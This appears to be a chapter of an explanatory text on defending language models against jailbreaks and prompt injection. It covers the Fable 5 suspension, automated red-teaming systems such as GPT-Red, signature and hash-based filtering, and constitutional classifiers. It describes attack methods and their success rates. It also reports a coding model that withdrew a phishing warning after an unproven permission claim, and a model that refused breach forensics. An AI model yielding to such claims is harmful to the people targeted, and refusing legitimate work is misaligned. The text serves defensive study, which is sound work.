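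The government gave little public explanation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the order cited national security but did not specify the concern. Three days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a news report on what might satisfy officials. One option was to ensure that nobody could jailbreak the models, though the report noted that this might be impossible. Otherwise, according to a source familiar with the administration's thinking, the outcome might depend mainly on Anthropic's attitude, since officials had felt dismissed.

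The case for caution was reasonable. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts. Fable 5 was the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Three days after the release, officials had evidence that someone had bypassed the safeguards, and they could not yet know how much more of the model's abilities the method would expose.

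Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every other model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. The company argued that defenders used such abilities every day, and that no leading developer could release a new model if the government recalled models over every narrow jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Willison cited on June 16, also argued that the order harmed American cyber defense.

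The comparison with other models is the most important evidence in the dispute, and it favors Anthropic. Denying attackers Fable 5 does little good if they can get the same result from a model that anyone can download. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks, and the government then withdrew the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

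The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both versions on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocked a request, the system notified the user and passed the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

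The figure of over 99% is good evidence that Anthropic closed this bypass. Because it measures how well the classifier stops a technique the company already knew about, it is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by changing the technique. Anthropic wrote that people would probably find more jailbreaks, eventually including universal ones, and that it aimed to find the serious ones first. As of June 30, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

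The suspension also shows that a defender without a fix can still stop attacks by switching the system off. Fable 5 had been available for three days when it went offline for 19 days. The shutdown blocked legitimate users as well as attackers, so it is a reasonable response only to a sufficiently serious bypass. The bypass in this case was narrow, and the shutdown probably did more harm than the bypass would have.

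### Blocking more than necessary

Anthropic designs its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra coverage a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

For example, suppose a classifier scores requests for risk from 0 to 100, and every harmful request scores at least 80. If the classifier blocks only scores of 80 or more, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 5 points will get some harmful requests through. If it blocks scores of 50 or more, the same disguise helps only requests that scored between 50 and 55, none of which is harmful. The attacker now needs to lower the score by more than 30 points to get a harmful request through. But the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80.

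In the time model, the margin increases *a* for dangerous bypasses. It also means that some successful bypasses give the attacker nothing dangerous. Anthropic placed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30, including Amazon's, in this group.

The margin is useful only if the developer has put the most harmful requests far from the threshold, which is hard in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It tries to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as testing a client's systems by breaking into them. It also blocks much of the low-risk work, where most of the safety margin lies. The classifiers are meant to allow the last group, which includes debugging and installing security updates, but they sometimes block it by mistake.

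A legitimate break-in test differs from a crime in who ordered it, and a prompt is poor evidence of that. An honest tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request, so a better classifier would not be enough. Anthropic said it would block the high-risk group until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

A developer can narrow the margin later. Fable 5's biology classifier was also very broad at first, and Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its rules, with advice from outside experts, to permit more harmless uses. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. With this approach, users put up with false alarms early on while the developer learns which requests it can safely allow.

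### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 lasted more than two weeks partly because the two sides had not agreed on how to measure severity. Anthropic then began to draft a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would also open a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers could submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

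The draft scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

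The sum of the scores determines a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is level 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that bypass would probably be level 0.

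Anthropic promised to start putting temporary protections in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both measures would shorten *d* for the bypasses where delay does the most harm, and let the company take more time to test fixes for the rest.

The capability score depends on what other tools can do at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

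This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one company's model, since attackers could still get the same ability elsewhere. But it is a poor measure of the total danger. If several companies release models with the same new offensive ability, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what the others already provide, so it can score low even though attackers can do much more than a year before.

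## Do automated red-teaming models favor the attacker or the defender?

A developer who relies on jailbreak reports can start fixing a jailbreak only after somebody else has found it. Many developers therefore also look for weaknesses themselves, increasingly with automated red-teaming models. Attackers can use such models too, so how much the defender benefits depends on how well it uses its head start.

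An automated red-teaming model works in a loop, whether an attacker or a defender runs it. It proposes an input, the target responds, and a program or another model scores how close the attempt came to success. The red-teaming model then uses the score to make a better attempt.

### Learning to attack

An early example is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), in which Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test inputs for another. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a paper on training attackers and defenders together, describes most early systems as generating test cases directly in this way. Some later systems let the attacking model adjust to the target's responses, but the model itself did not get better at attacking.

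Reinforcement learning removes this limit by changing the model's parameters to make successful attacks more likely. But a model trained only to succeed tends to repeat one trick that works. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier methods usually produced varied attacks or effective ones, but not both. Their system generated a wide range of goals before it searched for attacks.

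Variety matters more to the defender, since an attacker needs only one technique that works.

### What attackers gain

Spammers could already use templates to produce many variants of a message, but a person had to write the template and notice when filters began to catch it. An automated red-teaming model can do both jobs. It can target whichever detector is in place without information about how the detector works, as long as it gets some sign of whether an attempt came closer to evading it.

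Automated red-teaming also requires little skill from its user. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) found that reasoning models could jailbreak widely used models with no human help after the initial instructions, although some targets resisted far better than others. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that even small models trained for the purpose have jailbroken much larger ones. AI can also improve the attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with full access to the target models started from more than 30 published methods and devised stronger ones, mostly by recombining known ideas.

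*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research organization FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak through automated search. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cyber attacks. Its toolkit automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. The estimate was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

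Almost anyone can spend $300, so the results for the two weaker models support the case for the attacker. But all four models faced the same attacks, and differences in their defenses made the strongest more than a hundred times as expensive to break as the weakest. FAR.AI reported that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against.

The $14,000 is a lower limit for one toolkit, and a state or criminal group could easily afford it. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker, but for some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An attacker can also switch from a well-defended model to a weaker one, so a developer's defenses may do more for its model's reputation than for the public.

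### Searching before release

A developer can attack its own model before anyone else has access to it. The developer can make as many attempts as its computing power allows, while an outsider has to work within rate limits and may lose their account. Attackers can't exploit a bypass that the developer finds and closes before release.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses these advantages. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that reads pages and acts for the user, so an injection in any page or email might redirect it. OpenAI trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning to find such injections. The model could test an attack in a simulator before settling on it, and the simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outside users, so it expected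 access to the reasoning to give its own attacker an advantage over outside attackers.

The attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

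OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Its stated aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive, but its December post gives no figures for how much harder they had become.

In July 2026 OpenAI published figures for GPT-Red, a much larger attacker. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). When the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red had to find another. Adversarial training of image classifiers worked in a similar way.

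Smaller experiments support the design. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against an unchanging one. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but with many it learned to look for each defender's weakness.

OpenAI's summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a prompt injection contest, compared with 13% for human red teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

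Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests, using material they had kept out of the training: the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, several datasets, and all programming tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Scoring errors may explain some of the failures, but these results are a better guide to unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05% figure. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

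Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red has since also found prompt injections that spread much like a computer worm. In simulations, agents copied them into their own emails and files. OpenAI had seen no effects outside the simulations and planned to train future models against such attacks.

### Can a model tailor an attack to a new defense?

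In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks must be tailored to each defense and cannot be automated. Tramèr later joined Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in testing whether language models could do this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, they narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 that proposed reasonably different image defenses and had public code. Most of the code no longer ran, but 46 papers yielded 51 working defenses. They added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course on attacking such defenses.

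The researchers gave an AI agent the code of a defense and 1,000 images. The agent could alter the images within the usual limits, and it succeeded if the defense's accuracy fell below half its original value. The table combines these results with newer ones from the final version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025).

| Attacker | Simplified defenses broken | Published defenses broken |
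|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 2020 conclusion was therefore too strong. Each defense does need its own attack, but an agent can sometimes write it. In the first version of the study, this cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

Most of the published defenses survived, but often for reasons unrelated to their quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 to run in the form an attack requires, calculated gradients for 22 of those, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version did not have. These are ordinary programming problems, and Carlini and colleagues noted that models' scores on a test of repairing real software had risen from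 4% to 55% in less than a year. The 2025 results are therefore likely to be far too low for current models.

Another failure is closer to what Tramèr and colleagues meant. When a defense gave misleading gradients, the agent in the first version never worked out how to get around them, which human researchers had done in 2018. Agents may also have succeeded in some cases partly by remembering known attacks, since other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because agents did not do significantly better even when given the relevant attack paper.

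Tailored attacks that take little effort to produce would be useful to defenders too. A journal or a customer could use an agent to attack every new defense instead of trusting the designer's own tests.

### What better access is worth

Being able to test attacks on the target explains part of GPT-Red's lead over people. Wallace and colleagues also ran the contest scenarios with GPT-5.5, the model they had trained GPT-Red from. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red teamers when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them, though still not as well as GPT-Red.

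An outsider who can query a target many times can therefore get some of GPT-Red's advantage without training anything. Rate limits make this harder, but a developer cannot impose them on an open-weight model, because attackers can run it on their own computers. The developer also cannot update those copies.

The defender's advantages are also expensive. OpenAI spent about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for its recent commercial models, and called it the largest documented safety training run. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers cannot exploit it. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot afford anything similar and usually cannot see inside the model. Its position is not much better than an attacker's, except that it can test the product first. Automated red teaming therefore favors the defender most clearly when a large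 developer searches thoroughly for weaknesses before release and keeps control of the model afterwards. Without those conditions, it may well favor the attacker.

### Do the attacks resemble real ones?

A developer gains little from finding attacks that no outsider could carry out. Wallace and colleagues therefore allowed GPT-Red to change only what a realistic attacker might control, such as one search result, and automatically rejected attempts that broke the rules. They also tested it on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to carry out all three unauthorized actions that OpenAI had chosen.

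That result shows that attacks from a simulation can work outside it, but real attackers may still use different ones. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the contest. This is encouraging because those attacks were devised without GPT-Red, but the evaluation was static, meaning that the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to GPT-5.6's defenses.

GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 has a different weakness as evidence of security, because GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker with other methods might do better, as a stronger one did against Gemini 4 Argon. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, and a crowd of contestants did outdo the automated search in the study of twelve defenses. According to the Atlas post, OpenAI partly addresses this by imitating the techniques it sees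 real attackers use and including them in its own search.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

Thousands of successful attacks may all use the same few techniques. Suppose there are *M* techniques worth trying, *w* of them work, and an attacker tries them in random order. The average number of techniques the attacker must try before finding one that works is

(*M* + 1)/(*w* + 1)

If 20 out of 100 techniques work, an attacker who tries them in random order needs an average of 4.8 attempts to find one that works. A developer who finds and fixes 18 of the 20 raises that average to about 34. A developer who collects thousands of versions of two techniques, and fixes those two, raises it only to 5.3.

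*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker gives a developer better training material. It ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. *PIPETTE* then trained some models to resist PISmith's injections and others to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested them on 40 new tasks with three attacks the models had not seen. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

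| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behavior | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behavior | 6 | 5 |

The attacker that had found more attacks produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. The others are one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The experiment is good evidence that a bigger collection of attacks does not guarantee a better defense, but only weak evidence that it makes the defense worse.

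He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to repetition. They used a language model to identify the strategies in each collection and rate how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. For both programs, the rating soon stopped rising even as the collections grew. These defensive tools shared a weakness with text signatures. Their features for encouraging variety measured differences in wording, which an attacking model can produce without changing its strategy.

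The proposed alternative, PIPETTE, favors successful attacks that the strategies found so far do not explain. Its rating kept rising, and adaptive attacks succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested. However, PIPETTE also trains the defending model in a new way, so the greater variety of attacks may account for only part of these results.

Some of the other trained models were harder to hijack partly because they completed fewer ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of these tasks before training, but only about 16% after the imitation training that gave it its lowest attack rates. Qwen3-4B, however, completed 65% with PIPETTE, compared with 62% before.

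Fixing one weakness can also open another. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on organizing automated attacks by technique, cites a model that developers trained to recognize injections in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted in. An average success rate cannot reveal such a problem if the test omits the relevant technique, so *AutoPI* recommends that evaluations also report which techniques they cover.

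## Where are signatures still worth having?

An attacker who can get what they want by asking has no reason to run an automated search. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, examines prompt logs that attackers left on machines running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The attackers had used the tools to write malware, run scams and look for software flaws. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding in the prompts. Most of the time the attacker simply claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition, and the model complied.

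### Attackers who claim permission

In one case, a model warned the operator of a bulk email platform that a planned mailing was close to phishing, because the recipients had never signed up for the service. The operator replied, without proof, that they were former users. The dataset names suggested otherwise, but the model withdrew its objection and came up with an innocent explanation for the names.

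Nasr and colleagues showed that a determined attacker can get past a filter, but the attackers in these logs rarely had to try hard. Making a model resistant to optimized attacks would therefore have done little to stop them.

Signatures that matched claims of permission would not have done much better, because honest security testers make the same claims and would be blocked too. Cisco Talos also found the files of an apparently legitimate researcher, who had told the model which systems a company allowed outsiders to test and had collected more than 40 findings. Nick Biasini, a Talos researcher, said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that models are in a tough spot because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

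Signatures are more promising against text that attackers save and reuse. One fraudster stored a false authorization in a model's memory, where it applied to every later session. The operators of an attack toolkit called Hephaestus ran campaigns over several months using 15 numbered playbooks. After seeing such a file once, an AI company could recognize it on other accounts with little risk of blocking honest users. An attacker could use a language model to reword the file in seconds, but has no reason to until someone starts blocking it.

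The attackers in the logs are probably not typical. Axios reports that attackers exposed the logs by mistake, so careful attackers are likely to be underrepresented. Some of the attackers who relied on simple claims might also have tried harder if the claims had failed. When one model refused to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, the attacker had an uncensored model do the work instead, which no signature at the first model's developer could have prevented.

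### Ten false alarms or a thousand

Signatures also cause few false alarms, which matters a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, including 100 attacks, 90 of which are copies of known ones. A signature list catches the 90 copies and raises 10 false alarms. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 95% of all attacks but raises about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless requests.

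| Defense | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature list | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Classifier | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| Signature list, after the 90 attackers change their wording | 0 | 10 | 0% |

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the list's alerts take about 8 hours a day and the classifier's about 91. The classifier catches five more attacks, but it raises about 200 additional false alarms for each one. Antivirus companies have kept signatures partly because signatures raise so few false alarms.

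If only half of the 90 attackers change their wording, the list still catches 45 attacks. The classifier may catch many of the reworded attacks, although its 95% catch rate could fall too.

The company could use both. If the list catches the 90 copies, the classifier has to find only the other ten attacks, so the company can set a stricter threshold for raising an alert. Suppose the classifier then catches five of the ten, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Together, the two defenses catch 95 attacks, as many as the classifier did alone, with about 110 false alarms instead of 1,000. The risk is that the stricter threshold depends on the list working. If the 90 attackers reword their attacks, the classifier has to find all 100 and may miss half of them.

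Some false alarms do more harm than wasting a reviewer's time. Cisco Talos reports that during a breach in July 2026, the main cloud-based language model used by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, refused to analyze forensic data, which delayed the company's response. A signature list could also block this kind of analysis, because the evidence may include an exact copy of the attack.

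### Images that offenders want unchanged

Someone writing a jailbreak can change every word as long as the new version works. But someone sharing a known image of child sexual abuse wants that particular image, so any altered copy still has to show the same thing. A company can therefore look for the image itself, which is both the harmful content and the part that doesn't change.

An ordinary file hash is too exact to match altered copies of a picture, so many companies use a perceptual hash, which gives similar values to pictures that look alike. The best known is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. According to Microsoft, PhotoDNA converts a picture to grayscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each small square. Resizing the picture or adding a small mark changes these numbers only a little, so the copy can still match the original.

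Companies use hash matching on a large scale. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, had 3,224,085 hashes on its list at that time, including 317,101 added during the year, according to its *All-time hash data*. In a survey described in the *Annual transparency report 2025* of the Tech Coalition, an industry group, 37 of the 57 member companies that responded reported using PhotoDNA. Britain's codes of practice for online services now require hash matching.

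The lists stay useful for years because the same files keep reappearing. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, fewer than half of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28% of them unique. Images of one child have appeared in its reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. These figures probably overstate how much of all such material is already known, because companies find many of the files by hash matching. Matching also spares analysts from viewing the same images again and gives them more time for new ones, which may show a child who is still in danger.

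The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) says that Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.54%. Yubo, a social app that uses automated tools to look for new abuse material and for adults grooming children, reported an error rate of 13%. The comparison is rough because the two companies calculated their rates differently and because recognizing grooming is much harder than recognizing a known picture.

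According to the Commission's report, Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, or about one in 370,000. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have raised about 9.6 million false alarms on the same items.

*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) and *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) show that perceptual hashes can miss altered copies and match pictures that look different. A match is therefore a good reason for a person to review a file, but not proof of what the file shows.

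Hash lists also cannot recognize new images until somebody finds them and an analyst adds them. Generative AI makes this limit more serious because offenders can use it to produce new images or alter existing ones. NCMEC has categorized more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023. Once analysts add such an image to the list, companies can match later copies of it.

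### Tracing attacks and warning other companies

A signature can be useful even after attackers have stopped using the attack it describes, because they usually can't change the copies already in a company's logs. The company can search those logs for earlier victims or for other accounts that used the same text. Unit 42 searched its customers' records this way for 405 malware samples, using their hashes.

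Matches can also help investigators identify who is behind an attack. In the bulk email case, Cisco Talos found that the operator's web domain had belonged to a social site active from 2009 to 2011. The site had collected its users' address books and sent invitations to people who had never signed up. Registration records linked the old site and the new operation to the same company, which undermined the operator's claim that the recipients were all former users.

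AI tools can leave traces of their own. Securitricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026), a brief summary of research on attacks against five applications, reports that models copied parts of the attackers' cover stories into the attack traffic, even into passwords. Defenders can search for this text until attackers learn to remove it. But several independent attackers left such traces, so a match may reveal how an attack was produced without identifying the attacker. Attackers also build on public code, as one French-speaking operator in the Talos logs did, so two attacks may match only because both attackers copied the same source.

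Sharing signatures lets one company's discovery protect others, much as Razor's users protected one another from spam. Hashes are especially easy to share because the sender does not have to pass on the illegal picture. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that when the company finds new abuse material, it may create a hash and share it through NCMEC so that other companies can find copies. Members of the Tech Coalition also exchange warnings through a program called Lantern, because abuse often spans several services and each company sees only part of it.

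Companies can share descriptions of attack methods as well as exact signatures. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of AI-assisted attacks investigated by Anthropic into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques. They also contributed some of the results to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. A description of a technique remains useful after attackers change their code or wording, but a filter can't match it directly, so defenders still have to work out what the technique looks like on their own systems.

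### Testing old attacks on new versions

Retraining a model can make it vulnerable again to an attack that an earlier version resisted. Developers can check for this by storing every successful attack and trying them all on each new version, much as software engineers keep a test for every bug they fix. A static evaluation works here because developers only want to know whether particular old attacks work again.

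The developer should run these tests both with and without the signature list. Otherwise the list may block the stored attacks before they reach the model, and a model that has become vulnerable again will appear safe. Including some reworded attacks also helps, in case the original fix covered only the exact text.

Trying each old attack once is not enough, because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. If an old attack now works 5% of the time, the developer needs about 60 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

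### When a signature pays for itself

A signature used for blocking is worth its cost if

*n* × *h* > *w* + *m* × *k*

Here *n* is the number of attacks the signature stops before attackers change them, *h* is the harm each of those attacks would have done, *w* is the cost of writing and testing the signature, *m* is the number of false alarms it causes, and *k* is the cost of each false alarm. Suppose the signature costs $200 to write and test and causes 10 false alarms at $10 each, for a total of $300. If each attack would have done $20 of harm, the signature is worth having only if it stops more than 15 attacks.

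A jailbreak that thousands of people copy from a website could easily pass that threshold, and a widely shared abuse image may exceed it many times over, but an attack written for one target may never appear again. Signatures can also deter spammers with thin profit margins, who may give up instead of paying for a new disguise.

Language models affect both sides of the inequality. They can reduce *w* by writing signatures automatically, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, but they can also reduce *n* by making it easy to reword every attack. If no two attacks match, *n* is zero, and even a signature that takes no effort to write will block nothing.

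The formula leaves out the harm done by the first attack, so it is no guide where a single success could be catastrophic.

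## What holds up better than recognizing known attacks?

When a single successful attack could be catastrophic, a defense has to stop attacks that nobody has seen before. One way is to check the model's answers for dangerous information. A request for such information can take countless forms, but the attacker gains nothing unless the answer contains it. A filter that recognizes these answers does not need a record of the jailbreaks that produce them.

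### Filters trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic builds filters of this kind. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Under the rules on chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse requests then writes many prompts and answers of each kind. Software translates and rewords them or puts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated red-teaming model adds more attacks. The developers train two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's prompt, and the other rescores the answer after every token, so it can cut the answer off partway.

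The training material still includes known jailbreaks, but the rules let developers cover a new danger before anyone has attacked. Developers can also change what a filter blocks by editing the rules, as Anthropic later did for Fable 5's biology classifier.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

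The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that scored points simply because they were so long. One report looked like a complete success until Anthropic found a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The evaluation was static, although some of the prompts were designed to get around classifiers.

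A public test in February 2025 let attackers try to adapt to the improved approach. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had a technique that Anthropic considered borderline.

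Attackers in this test had two advantages they would normally lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. But the system had been public for only a few days.

Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because dangerous projects usually have many steps. In the prototype test, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). A universal jailbreak removes this protection because a technique that works at one step will probably work at the others.

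### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. As Glukhov and colleagues had argued, a filter that sees only the answer cannot reliably recognize the disguise. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt.

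That classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put a lighter one in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

The table compares the systems. A serious bypass is a technique that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

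| System | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Computing cost | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system's single bypass took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. One bypass is too few for a precise comparison. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 bypasses on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together provide better evidence. They had 8 bypasses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the questions, rewards and protected models changed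 between tests.

The reductions in computation and refusals are clearer. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 2025 version's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the first system in the table, the drop is about a third.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the program found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

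Unlike most other defenses, these filters have faced adaptive attackers for thousands of hours. The tests show that breaking them takes days of skilled work or good automation, while breaking an unprotected model might take minutes.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

A prompt injection does damage only if the agent can act on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that careful design may therefore keep an agent secure even if its model is vulnerable.

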